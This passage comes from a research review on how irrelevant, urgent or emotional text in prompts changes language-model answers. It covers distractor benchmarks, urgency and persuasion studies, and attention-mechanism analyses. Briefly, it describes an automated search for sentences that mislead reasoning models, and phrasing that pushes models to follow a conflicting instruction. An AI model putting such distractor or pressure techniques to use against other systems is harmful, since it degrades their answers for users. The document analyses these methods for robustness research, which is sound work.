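Choosing the most effective remarks made the drops in accuracy larger, but accounts for only part of them. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, choosing the most effective wrong option and choosing the most effective wording each lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 6.1 points more than a random pick from the same pool. The models' total drops were 21 and 30 points, respectively.

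A remark does more damage when the model holds its correct answer less firmly. Hong and colleagues ranked the questions that a model had answered correctly by how far the correct option led the one the remark supported. In the quarter with the narrowest leads, the remark changed 57% to 78% of answers to the option it supported, compared with 10% to 25% in the quarter with the widest leads. All nine models also did worst when the remark came at the end of the case, where their accuracy was 4 to 11 points lower than with the same remark at the beginning or in the middle. This may be because a remark is more salient at the end, but it may also be because it is closer to the question.

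### Cat facts in maths problems

Researchers reported very large effects in early maths tests. In 2023, Shi and colleagues added irrelevant text to school arithmetic problems and found that accuracy fell by up to 35%. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues reported falls of up to 65% on GSM-NoOp, a test that adds statements irrelevant to the calculation. Vishwanath and colleagues cite both figures as background. The models in the two earlier studies are now several generations old.

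In a better-known study, *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that would mislead a model when added to any maths problem. They used an automated search against DeepSeek V3, which is cheaper to run than a reasoning model, and then tried the successful attacks on DeepSeek R1. They found that only 60% of the altered problems that fooled R1 still had their original meaning, so a new answer to the others might have been correct.

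The researchers chose three sentences from the surviving attacks that do not depend on the problem, and added each to 225 new problems. The table gives the error rate as a multiple of the usual rate, so 1.0 means no change.

| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | Smaller model trained on R1's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to save at least 20% of earnings | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| The fact that cats sleep for most of their lives | 1.0 | 1.24 |
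| A question suggesting that the answer might be around 175 | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

Only the cat sentence is a true statement of fact, and it had the weakest effect. According to the paper's summary, it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but R1 made no more errors than usual with it, and the smaller model made about a quarter more. R1 made more errors with the suggestive question and the financial advice, both of which contain a number that a model could mistake for part of the problem.

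The threefold increase is also less impressive than it sounds. It counts a problem as an error if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, which gives the model three chances to fail. R1's usual error rate was 1.5%. If that is the rate for a single attempt, three independent attempts with nothing added would produce at least one error on

1 − 0.985³ = 4.4%

of problems. Rajeev and colleagues report 4.5%. The same calculation for the smaller model gives 8.2%, and they report 8.0%. Errors on the same problem are probably not independent, since hard problems stay hard, so the sentences may have had some effect. But most of the reported increase could come from counting three attempts against one. The numbers are also small, since 1.5% of 225 problems is only three or four.

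The added irrelevant sentences lengthened these models' responses far more often than they caused wrong answers. R1's response was more than one and a half times its usual length in 28% of cases, and that of OpenAI's o1 in 26%.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning before answering may help a model disregard irrelevant statements. Hong and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and off. The original medical remarks lowered its accuracy by 7.5 points with reasoning on and 13.1 points with it off. Their harder remarks lowered it by 20.5 and 29.7 points, respectively. Reasoning therefore reduced the loss by about 43% on the original remarks and 31% on the harder ones.

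Simply asking a model to write out its steps helped less. It reduced the loss on the harder remarks from 29.7 to 26.0 points for Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, and from 21.1 to 20.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. In one case, the patient's aunt mentions that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers. Llama called the parrot a red herring in its written reasoning, but still used it as a clue and chose teardrop cells instead of the correct answer, smudge cells.

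More reasoning can also lower accuracy, a pattern known as inverse scaling. This seems to depend on how closely the added text relates to the task. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) includes simple counting problems, such as how many fruits a person has with an apple and an orange, padded with remarks from unrelated fields. When the remarks were about cognitive biases, such as beginners' tendency to overestimate their skill, accuracy stayed near perfect however long the models reasoned. The answers to these problems are obvious, so the result may not carry over to harder ones.

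In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models on 11 sets of tasks, including document questions, maths and the use of software tools. They added a random document, a random chat history or a "hard negative", a passage that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. They report that performance dropped by up to 80%.

The 80% drop depends heavily on the use of the harmonic mean, which gives the most weight to the lowest scores. The drop is for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model whose score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8 with hard negatives. That one score pulls the harmonic mean down from 32.4 to 6.3. An ordinary average of the same 11 scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, which is still a large drop of 45%.

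The random documents are the best match for true but irrelevant text, since they come from a collection based on Wikipedia. They lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's ordinary average from 80 to 74. The hard negatives lowered scores far more, but Lee and colleagues report checking only that they did not help with the answer, not that they were true. On a test that requires combining several documents, where a made-up passage could easily contradict the real ones, Gemini scored 84% with nothing added, 81% with a random document and 33% with a hard negative. On competition maths, where the answer does not depend on any document, the hard negative lowered its score only from 88% to 83%.

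Lee and colleagues also found that with these distractors, accuracy fell as the models' reasoning grew longer. They conclude that extra reasoning leads models to misread the noise more. But question difficulty could also explain this pattern, because models tend to reason longer on hard questions and get them wrong. The Qwen3-8B comparison is better evidence because it uses the same questions and changes only whether the model reasons.

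When Lee and colleagues let the models use a search tool and a calculator over several steps, accuracy rose above that of the plain models on clean prompts but fell below it on noisy ones. They suggest that the models relied on whatever a tool returned and carried early mistakes into later steps.

These results make it hard to predict how the much stronger models of late 2026 would do, because every model tested dates from 2025 or earlier, even in the two papers from October 2026. In the medical test by Vishwanath and colleagues, models that started with higher accuracy lost less. In TruthTrap, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest accuracy with nothing added, but one of the largest falls when only the hint was added. When the prompt also included the explanation, the strongest models lost almost no accuracy.

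### The tests compared

The effects in the table are on different scales. Some are percentage points lost over all questions, some are shares of previously correct answers, and some are relative changes.

| Study and added text | True? | Relevant? | Length control? | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafiei and colleagues, 2026: hints about Iran | Yes | Same subject, but off-target | No | Accuracy down 24 to 26 points |
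| Wang and colleagues, 2026: facts with the wrong scope | Yes | Same subject, but off-target | No neutral text; matched false statements | 29% of correct answers moved to the wrong option |
| Vishwanath and colleagues, 2025: remarks in medical cases | Only within the fictional case | No | No | Down 1 to 18 points |
| Vishwanath and colleagues, 2025: textbook paragraphs | Presumably | Related to the question | No | From 10 points down to 2 points up |
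| Hong and colleagues, 2026: harder medical remarks | Only within the fictional case | No | Partly; remarks favouring the right option raised accuracy | Down 19 to 32 points |
| Rajeev and colleagues, 2025: cat fact in maths problems | Yes | No | No neutral text; two other added sentences | Errors unchanged in one model, up 24% in the other |
| *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, 2025: remarks on cognitive biases | Partly | No | No | Accuracy near perfect |
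| Lee and colleagues, 2026: random documents | Probably | No | No | Down 8% to 64%, relative, by harmonic mean |
| Lee and colleagues, 2026: hard negatives | Unchecked | Resembles the question | Roughly, through the random documents | Down 30% to 81%, relative, by harmonic mean |

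## Does urgent or emphatic wording matter apart from what is said?

On questions with a right answer, urgent or emotional wording usually changes accuracy by no more than a percentage point or two, and sometimes raises it. It has a much larger effect on which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. But in most of these tests, the urgent wording is part of a request or a remark about the user's feelings, whereas the GPT-2 warning combined it with a critical claim about a named branch.

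### A design that separates emphasis from content

The Jamalzadeh question allows a cleaner test, because the first wife came from Switzerland no matter what anyone adds about the second. An experimenter could add one of four true sentences to the question.

| | Plain | Emphatic |
|---|---|---|
| Fact about the second marriage | In 1931 Jamalzadeh married Margaret Egert, a German student in Geneva. | URGENT! In 1931 Jamalzadeh MARRIED Margaret Egert, a GERMAN student in Geneva! |
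| Fact about something else | In 1969 Neil Armstrong, an American astronaut, walked on the Moon. | URGENT! In 1969 Neil Armstrong, an AMERICAN astronaut, WALKED on the Moon! |

For each row, the cost of emphasis is

E = log(p_plain / p_emphatic)

where both terms are probabilities of the correct answer. If emphasis disturbs a model whatever the sentence is about, E will be similar in the two rows. If emphasis makes a model rely more on the fact it marks, E will be larger for the marriage. If E is zero in both rows, the content did all the work.

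Suppose the probability of "Switzerland" is 0.30 after the plain marriage fact and 0.20 after the emphatic one, and 0.58 after the plain Moon fact and 0.55 after the emphatic one. Then E is 0.41 for the marriage and 0.05 for the Moon, so emphasis would matter mainly when the fact is misleading. Content would matter more than emphasis, since replacing the plain Moon fact with the plain marriage fact lowers the log probability of "Switzerland" by log(0.58 / 0.30) = 0.66.

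The plain sentences would need a few neutral words to match the emphatic ones in length, and such filler can raise or lower accuracy. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, put purely procedural exchanges before true-or-false questions. They improved the accuracy of DeepSeek-7B, while for Qwen2.5-7B they lowered accuracy at first and raised it as the conversation grew longer.

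A label such as "URGENT" also adds meaning, because it implies that the sentence matters, which is misleading here. A fuller test would include capitals and exclamation marks with no label. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), a study of Google's Gemma 4, instead has pairs of templates that keep the same meaning with and without a label. One template opens with "Update:", and its partner gives the same new specification in an ordinary sentence.

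Speech can separate emphasis from content even more cleanly, because a voice can add emphasis without adding words. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) tests every combination of neutral or frustrated voice and neutral or frustrated wording. Neither kind of frustration detectably changed how long the models' responses were or how often they included soothing phrases.

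### Urgency and emotion around a question

In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of urgency on six open models, using 2,017 questions. They asked each question with a standard prompt and again with an extra line such as "I'm in a big hurry right now. Please give me the answer quickly!!!"

| Questions | Largest fall in accuracy | Largest rise in accuracy | Average change in answer length |
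|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday science and common sense | 0.4 points | 0.9 points | −10.6% |
| School maths | 0.3 points | 0.9 points | −8.4% |
| Graduate-level science | None | 4.2 points | −5.5% |

The graduate-level set has only 198 questions, so 4.2 points is about eight questions. Wang, Bai and colleagues suggest that a request for speed may cut out unnecessary reasoning that leads to mistakes. That would be an effect of asking for a quick answer rather than of urgency itself. Still, the results show that an urgent line with three exclamation marks does not necessarily stop a model from giving answers it would otherwise give.

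An informal experiment in 2025 also placed a fixed phrase before each unchanged question, again with six open models. A phrase calling the task time-critical lowered the median score on graduate-level science by 6.8% relative to no phrase. It changed scores on programming and common misconceptions by less than 2%. The typical standard error on the science test was 8.6%, so even the 6.8% drop could be noise.

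Results for emotional wording are similar. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, added a sentence expressing fear, anger, happiness, sadness, disgust or surprise to questions from six benchmarks. Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. The effects varied more on a test of social reasoning, but had no consistent direction.

They also varied the strength of an emotion while holding everything else fixed. The sentence added to medical exam questions was "I am afraid", "I am very afraid" or "I am extremely afraid", with equivalents for the other emotions. Accuracy stayed close to the baseline at all three levels, with a slight downward trend. This is one of the few tests that change intensity and almost nothing else, although the added sentence describes the user and doesn't mark any fact as important.

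In the school maths tests, adding an emotional sentence before, inside or after a problem never lowered a model's accuracy by more than 1.8 points. Paraphrasing the whole problem to express the emotion lowered it by 1.3 to 7.8 points. The larger losses may have little to do with emotion, because a paraphrase can blur a quantity or a condition. A test of emotional wording therefore has to keep the question itself the same.

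Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, found that threats and rewards, despite their reputation for improving answers, had no meaningful overall effect on performance on difficult academic benchmarks. Accuracy on individual questions sometimes changed a lot, but in no predictable direction, so a single prompt, such as the GPT-2 warning, is weak evidence of a general effect. *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (2025) does report improvements under threat, but acknowledges that more complex prompts or raised expectations could explain them.

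Some of these prompts also combine several elements. The threatening version in *Mind Your Tone* (2026) contains a threat to destroy the model, insults, and a statement of low confidence in it. If accuracy changed, it would be hard to tell which element caused the change.

Rudeness has no consistent effect. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared wordings from very polite to very rude on three models and found small differences, most of them not statistically significant. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), a rude tone gave ChatGPT-4o its highest accuracy and Gemini 2.5 Flash its lowest.

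Formatting can matter far more than any of this. In one set of results from *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), accuracy ranged from 35% to 75% depending on the separator character used in the prompt. In another set, nearly every separator gave about 80%. A separator doesn't mark any statement as important, so emphasis doesn't explain the difference. Capitals could therefore also have an effect unrelated to urgency, and none of the experiments here tests capitals alone.

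### Urgency attached to an instruction

Urgency has a clear effect when a model has to choose between instructions. In *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 pairs of harmless but incompatible instructions, such as to argue that remote work improves productivity and to argue that it reduces productivity. They put a short phrase before the second instruction and recorded how often five open models followed only the second instruction.

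| Text before the second instruction | Followed only the second instruction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% |
| Nonsense text of similar length | 26% |
| Hypothetical framing | 25% |
| Distress or urgency | 52% |
| Appeal to a favour owed | 63% |

Urgent phrases raised the rate by 48 points, and nonsense text raised it by 22. The 26-point difference is good evidence that urgent phrases do more than fill space, and all five models had a higher rate with urgent phrases than with nonsense. Hypothetical phrases, which are meaningful but not pressing, raised the rate no more than nonsense did.

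This is a change of priority rather than a loss of a correct answer, because neither instruction is wrong. A helpful person would also attend first to someone who writes "In crisis mode - need help right now". The experiment also has no calm sentence with the same content, so it cannot separate the effect of an emergency from the effect of describing it emphatically.

### One claim in nineteen wordings

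*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to holding a factual claim fixed while changing its wording. The researchers replaced each of 3,462 facts with a false alternative and expressed each falsehood in 19 ways. For example, they also presented "The capital of France is London" as a rumour, a command to remember it, a remark to a child and an angry demand to accept it.

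After each statement, the model answered two yes-or-no questions, one about the true answer and one about the false one. It counted as persuaded only if it rejected the truth and accepted the falsehood. Asking both questions guards against a general preference for "yes" or "no". Du, Kümpel and colleagues kept only facts that the model got right with no statement added, and measured

rate of persuasion = persuaded / (persuaded + kept the true answer)

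across 16 models with between 1 and 30 billion parameters.

Emotional appeals ranked among the more persuasive wordings, along with commands, appeals to authority, suppositions, formal language and remarks to a child. Tentative statements, questions, counterfactuals and reports of someone else's belief ranked among the less persuasive. Statements with "definitely" added fell in neither group.

This is only weak evidence that emphasis persuades. The statistical test compared each wording's rank with a random order of all 19 wordings, not with the plain statement, so an emotional appeal could rank high without persuading more often than the same claim stated calmly. The example of an emotional appeal also orders the model to accept the claim, and commands ranked high even without strong emotion. Formal language, which is hardly urgent, also did well.

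Some of the persuasion may also be reasonable, since a user who writes "Suppose London is the capital of France" has invited the model to answer on that basis. Every statement in these experiments was false, so they tested whether a model accepts a claim that contradicts what it learned in training. They did not measure how urgency affects an off-target fact, which contradicts nothing, so a model can accept it completely and still give the right answer.

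### Concrete details in SaliTrap

A detail can stand out without sounding urgent. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres from home, Gemini and DeepSeek both recommended walking because the distance was short, even though the car has to be there. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) call this salience bias in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests that surround an impossible plan with concrete details.

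One request asks how many trips a worker needs to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel. Another asks how much change a supermarket will give to a customer who pays in amusement-park tokens. The distances, prices and times are true within the story, and each request contains six numbers on average. To answer correctly, a model has to explain why the plan can't work and decline to carry it out.

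| Model | Avoided the trap | Noticed it but went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.2% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% | 22.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 23.9% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% | 16.1% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 18.0% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.1% | 27.8% |
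| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 23.8% |

These error rates don't represent everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept a request only if a strong model had failed on it, and rewrote those that the model handled correctly. They used four models for this (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) that are also in the table, so the selection may have lowered those models' scores in particular. Up to five requests come from the same original scenario, so the effective sample is smaller than 1,145.

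Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 went ahead 86.2% of the time after recognising the trap, but that figure excludes every response in which the model recognised the trap and declined. Including those responses lowers the rate to about 56%. The same correction lowers Claude Opus 4.7's rate from 53.1% to about 17%. Going ahead after recognising the trap is still common, but much less common than in the published figures.

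#### The effect of each added number

Models avoided the trap less often when there were more numerical details. Wu and colleagues show this trend in a graph but do not state how large the effect of each additional number was. The decline occurred with all four kinds of trap and was steepest where a tool lacked a necessary property, as with the funnel.

They also offer a simple mathematical model in which

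p / (1 − p) = e^(μ − λ₁ − λ₂ − …)

Here p is the chance of avoiding the trap, μ is how obvious the trap is without any numbers, and each λ is the pull of one number. A number with λ = 0.2 would lower a 50% chance to 45%. But no λ can be negative in this model, so the decline it predicts is built in.

The graph compares different requests, so those with more numbers may also be longer, more complicated or built around harder traps. A cleaner test would remove the numbers from a request one at a time and keep the rest of the wording. Without that test, SaliTrap can't show how much of the failure the numbers cause. It can't show the effect of urgency either, because the rewriting instructions called for something like "a user's urgent message" throughout.

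#### Removing the task

In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues retested four models on the cases where they had noticed the trap but gone ahead with the task. In one version, the researchers hinted that the premise might be impossible, and in a second they said outright that it was. In a third, they removed the whole task, including its numbers, and asked only whether the underlying claim was feasible. The table gives the share of former failures that became correct.

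| Version | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 60.1% | 89.6% | 98.8% | 92.9% |
| Told outright | 95.5% | 90.4% | 98.9% | 92.8% |
| Task removed | 94.1% | 91.3% | 96.5% | 90.1% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the task framing suppresses knowledge the models have. But their test covers only cases where the model had already mentioned the problem in its first response, so we would expect it to be able to state the problem again. The test leaves out the cases where a model never raised the problem, and in those the model may lack the knowledge. The numbers in the prompt also seem to matter less than the question asked. With a hint, three of the four models recovered about as often as they did with the task removed, even though the prompt still contained every number.

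#### Short prompts

Wu and colleagues also tried three short instructions on the full benchmark with two models. The best instruction was to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions met the task's basic requirements. It raised trap avoidance from 25.9% to 57.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 13.4% to 42.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A warning about hidden impossible premises raised it by about 21 percentage points for each model, and a fixed two-step check raised it by about 18.

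The two-step check almost eliminated outright failures, which fell from 27.1% to 0.2% for GLM-5.1. But that model avoided the trap in only 43.8% of cases, so in most of the rest it probably mentioned the problem and planned the task anyway. SaliTrap also includes no feasible requests, so an instruction that made a model object to feasible ones too could score just as well.

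## Does a salient statement take attention away from the evidence?

Measurements of real models give limited support to the idea that a salient statement can make a model lose the correct answer just by taking attention away from the evidence. The attention weights in each head sum to one, so a statement that gained enough weight could leave too little for the evidence. But added text usually takes a modest share of the weight, and much of that share comes from the first token of the prompt, where it had little effect.

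### The capture formula

bigsnarfdude derives the account from softmax. Suppose that N ordinary tokens each have an attention score of v and one salient token has a score of g. The salient token's share of the attention is

e^g / (N·e^v + e^g) = 1 / (1 + N·e^(−(g−v)))

As in any softmax, only the gap g − v matters. The table gives the salient token's share for contexts of three sizes.

| Gap in score | 9 ordinary tokens | 100 ordinary tokens | 10,000 ordinary tokens |
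|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2.2 | 50% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 4.4 | 90% | 45% | 0.8% |
| 6.8 | 99% | 90% | 8% |
| 11 | 99.98% | 99.8% | 86% |

bigsnarfdude's example has nine ordinary tokens and a gap of 11, which leaves the nine with 0.015% of the attention between them. The algebra is correct, but these scores are only illustrative, and the formula cannot show whether a warning ever scores that far above the text around it.

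bigsnarfdude also argues that a longer context offers little protection, because the gap needed for 90% capture grows only with the logarithm of N. It rises from 4.4 with nine ordinary tokens to 11.4 with 10,000. But the same formula means that a gap of 4.4, which captures 90% of a nine-token context, captures less than 1% of a 10,000-token one. Real messages also have several tokens. If M tokens share the high score, the gap each one needs falls by log M, or by 2.3 for ten tokens.

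### Dilution affects all older text equally

Let D be the sum of the exponentiated scores before the new token arrives. An older token with score s has a weight of e^s / D before and e^s / (D + e^g) after. The ratio of the two is

D / (D + e^g) = 1 − a

where a is the share that the new token takes. Every older token therefore keeps the same fraction, 1 − a, of its former weight, as long as its own score does not change.

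bigsnarfdude reported that attention to the negative branch fell by 97% in the GPT-2 experiment, though that figure is doubtful. For dilution alone to cause such a fall, the warning would have to receive at least 97% of the attention in the heads that had attended to the branch. With a ten-token warning and 80 ordinary tokens, each warning token would need an attention score about 5.7 higher than those of the ordinary tokens.

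Equal dilution also can't explain why one branch would outweigh the other. Suppose a head reads both branches and adds 2 to each of the logits for "negative" and "positive".

| What happens in the head | Added to "negative" | Added to "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 2 | 2 |
| The message takes half the attention, and its content favours neither word | 1 | 1 |
| The message takes half the attention, and its content adds 1 to "positive" | 1 | 2 |
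| The query changes, and only the negative branch loses half its weight | 1 | 2 |

Dilution alone weakens both words by the same amount. The message can favour "positive" only if it also adds content of its own or changes the query.

Dilution can do more harm when the evidence favours one answer. If a head adds 3 to the logit of the correct answer and 1 to that of a rival, a message that takes half the attention shrinks the lead from 2 to 1. Dilution can't reverse the lead within that head, but the model may then choose a rival whose logit is raised more by its other components. The subject of the message would not affect which rival gains. In TruthTrap, answers moved to the option that the hint supported, so those hints must have done more than dilute attention to the evidence.

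### How a statement can redirect attention

An added statement can change the query at the position where the model produces its answer, but the causal mask prevents it from changing the keys of earlier tokens. Changing the query takes more than one layer, because the first layer's query at that position depends only on the token there and its place in the prompt. In the first layer, the statement can dilute attention to the older tokens, but it can't favour one over another except through a small shift in position. The heads in that layer then add some of the statement's content to the running state. Later layers compute their queries from this state, and the new queries may match the keys of the positive branch better and those of the negative branch worse.

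The statement can also change the model's representations of the words between it and the last position. In the GPT-2 prompt, the question about which branch to investigate came after the warning, so the warning could alter how the model represented the question.

This kind of redirection depends on how the model interprets the statement. A calmly worded remark that negative values are unstable could redirect attention as easily as one in capitals, so evidence of redirected attention would not show that salience caused it.

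### Weight on the first token

Many attention heads put much of their weight on the first token of the prompt, whatever that token is. This is called an attention sink. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) traces it to the causal mask. Every later token can attend to the first one, but the first one receives no information from other tokens, which makes it a stable place for surplus weight.

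Attention heads differ greatly in how much weight they give to sinks. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, *Surgery* (2026) found a high sink weight in the first head of layer 32 and a low one in the first head of layer 1. Sinks can also form beyond the first position. When *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) doubled a 410-million-parameter model's input to about 8,000 tokens, the first position's weight fell by half, but the combined weight of the strongest sinks stayed the same.

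Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks are useful to a model. A head's weights must sum to one even when nothing in the prompt is relevant to its function, and a sink takes up weight while adding little to the head's output. That output is the sum of each value multiplied by its weight, so a weight of 0.8 on a value of size 0.1 adds only 0.08, less than the 0.2 added by a weight of 0.1 on a value of size 2. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) cites a proof that a sink pattern is equivalent to a zero output. Consistent with this, *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing the heads with the strongest first-token sinks had little effect.

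When a head puts most of its attention on a sink, a new statement would take attention mostly from the sink rather than from the evidence. Suppose a head puts 80% of its weight on the first token and 10% on the evidence, and a new statement takes 10% of the total. The first token drops to 72% and the evidence to 9%. But a head that was contributing very little may now add the statement's content to the running state. An average over all heads, such as the one in the GPT-2 experiment, hides the difference between heads that contribute almost nothing and heads that determine the answer, because it weights them equally.

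### Do wrong answers go with lost attention?

In the largest set of measurements, Liu recorded how much attention eight heads per model gave to the sentence containing the code in the secret-code task, over 126,473 trials with five small models. The attention left on that sentence explained between 35% and 58% of the variation in how much probability the correct code lost, while text length explained 2% to 8%.

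Most of this relationship depends on contradictions. Some added sentences gave a second code for the same river, and accuracy was 25% to 52% in contexts with at least one of these. When the added sentences gave codes only for other things, which makes them much closer to off-target facts, accuracy was 97% to 100%. Among contexts without a contradiction, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation in the loss.

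The models could also pay much less attention to the evidence and still answer correctly. Qwen2.5-1.5B's probability of giving the correct answer hardly fell until the weight on the evidence dropped to about 0.35, roughly half its level in a short prompt. Below that, the probability fell steeply, and by more than the lost weight would explain if one head simply passed the evidence on. A contradictory sentence could cause both the drop in attention and the drop in probability, because it takes weight from the evidence and supplies a rival code. Liu did not intervene on the attention weights, so these results show how well attention predicts failure but not what causes it.

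Lee and colleagues found that one small reasoning model attended more to irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems when its answer was wrong. They measured attention while the model was generating its answer, so the extra attention could be a result of the mistake. A model that has already started to use an irrelevant number will naturally attend to it again.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, gave ten open models prompts such as "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes even if X is false, but the models often checked the claim and answered no. Before the answer began, Nguyen and Salim measured the share of attention from the last prompt token to each false claim, averaged over all heads and layers.

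A longer claim can draw a larger share simply because it has more tokens. They therefore fitted a regression for each model:

share = b₀ + b₁ × (1 if the answer was wrong, otherwise 0) + b₂ × (number of tokens in the claim)

Here b₁ is the difference between wrong and right answers for claims of equal length.

| Model | Share, right answers | Share, wrong answers | Difference at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
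| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 3.8% | 7.1% | 2.9 points |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 3.5% | 5.7% | 1.5 points |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 5.4% | 7.1% | 1.5 points |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 8.5% | 9.8% | 1.2 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.5% | 2.4% | 0.7 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.3% | 2.1% | 0.8 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.3% | 1.8% | 0.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.6 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.03 points |

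The difference was statistically significant in every model except Llama 3.2 3B, and claim length explained only a small part of it. But the claim's share of attention is too small to take much away from the rest of the prompt. When that share rises from 3.8% to 7.1%, the rest of the prompt keeps about 97% of its former weight on average. Individual heads may change much more, but an overall shortage of attention can't explain these errors.

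Nguyen and Salim also reduced attention to the claim while the model was answering, by subtracting a constant from the relevant scores in every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on the belief questions from 73.9% to 82.4%, averaged over true and false claims. When they asked the model whether the claim was true, accuracy fell by only about one point, so the model had not just become more inclined to choose the first option. In eight of the other models, accuracy changed by about one point or less, and in Llama 3.2 3B it fell by 2.4 points. Attention to the claim therefore caused some of the errors in Llama 3.1 8B, but in most of the other models the extra attention may only have accompanied the errors.

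### Attention without influence

Santana and Vico (2026), in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, report the clearest case in which a model's attention did not match its behaviour. They gave Qwen3.5-4B tasks that required a tool that always failed. After repeated failures, they sent the model a message and recorded how much it attended to the message and whether it gave up on the tool.

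| Message | Attention to the message | Gave up |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8% |
| Technical notice | 0.25 | 8% |
| Friendly message saying the model could stop | 0.43 | 36% |
| The friendly message with its words scrambled | 0.55 | 8% |

The scrambled message drew the most attention but had no detectable effect on behaviour. It contained the same words as the friendly message, so length and vocabulary do not explain the difference between those two. Santana and Vico suggest that attention increased with how unexpected the words were. The friendly message was about 50% longer than the technical notice, so length may explain some of the gap between the friendly message and the notice.

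The experiment used a single small model, and the attention figures come from one of its 32 layers. Giving up on a broken tool is also not an error, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about lost answers. It does weaken the assumption that a message that receives more attention must have more influence. Capitals and alarm words might attract attention as scrambled text does, because they are unusual.

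The timing of attention also matters. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) examined cases where a model carried out a routine request without correcting a false claim in it. These failures were associated with too little attention to the claim in the early layers, while the model was settling on a type of response. Attention rose only after the model had committed to complying, a pattern that an average over layers would hide. The failures that Nguyen and Salim studied were instead associated with too much attention overall.

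Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that attention weights do not faithfully explain a model's predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that year that the weights can still be informative, even if they are not the only possible explanation. This debate was mostly about older kinds of model. Researchers can now test the effect of attention more directly by changing the weights, or the content that the heads pass on, and measuring what happens to the answer.

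### Where the weight comes from

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, made such changes in five open models: GPT-2 XL and four with about seven or eight billion parameters. They put unrelated text before unfinished sentences such as "The capital of Germany is". In one example, "Computers are useful" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. They then selected 20 heads per model in which attention to the unrelated text was associated with weaker support for the correct answer, excluding heads that the model uses to find answers in helpful text.

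The table shows how attention from the last position in these heads changed when a short unrelated statement was present. Relation words, such as "capital", identify what the question asks for.

| Model | Gained by the added text | Lost by the first token | Lost by the relation words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
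| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The added text took between 9% and 25% of the attention, even though the selection favoured heads that attended to it. In Llama and Mistral, nearly all of that attention was taken from the first token. The statements were calm, so a warning might take more, but a 97% fall would require several times as much.

The correct answer did get less support from these heads. Most of the loss came from weaker contributions by the rest of the prompt, and very little came from content in the added text that opposed the answer. In GPT-2 XL, for example, the relation words and the subject accounted for most of the drop. Lost attention would produce this pattern, but changed content could too, because the unrelated text came before the question and could alter the model's representation of every word in the question.

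Kukreja and colleagues separated these possibilities by splitting a head's output into P, the part from the added text, and U, the part from everything else. If the added text has a share a of the attention, blocking it changes the output from

P + U to U / (1 − a)

Blocking removes the added content and also reverses the dilution by scaling up everything else. The researchers could reverse only the dilution by keeping P and scaling up U alone.

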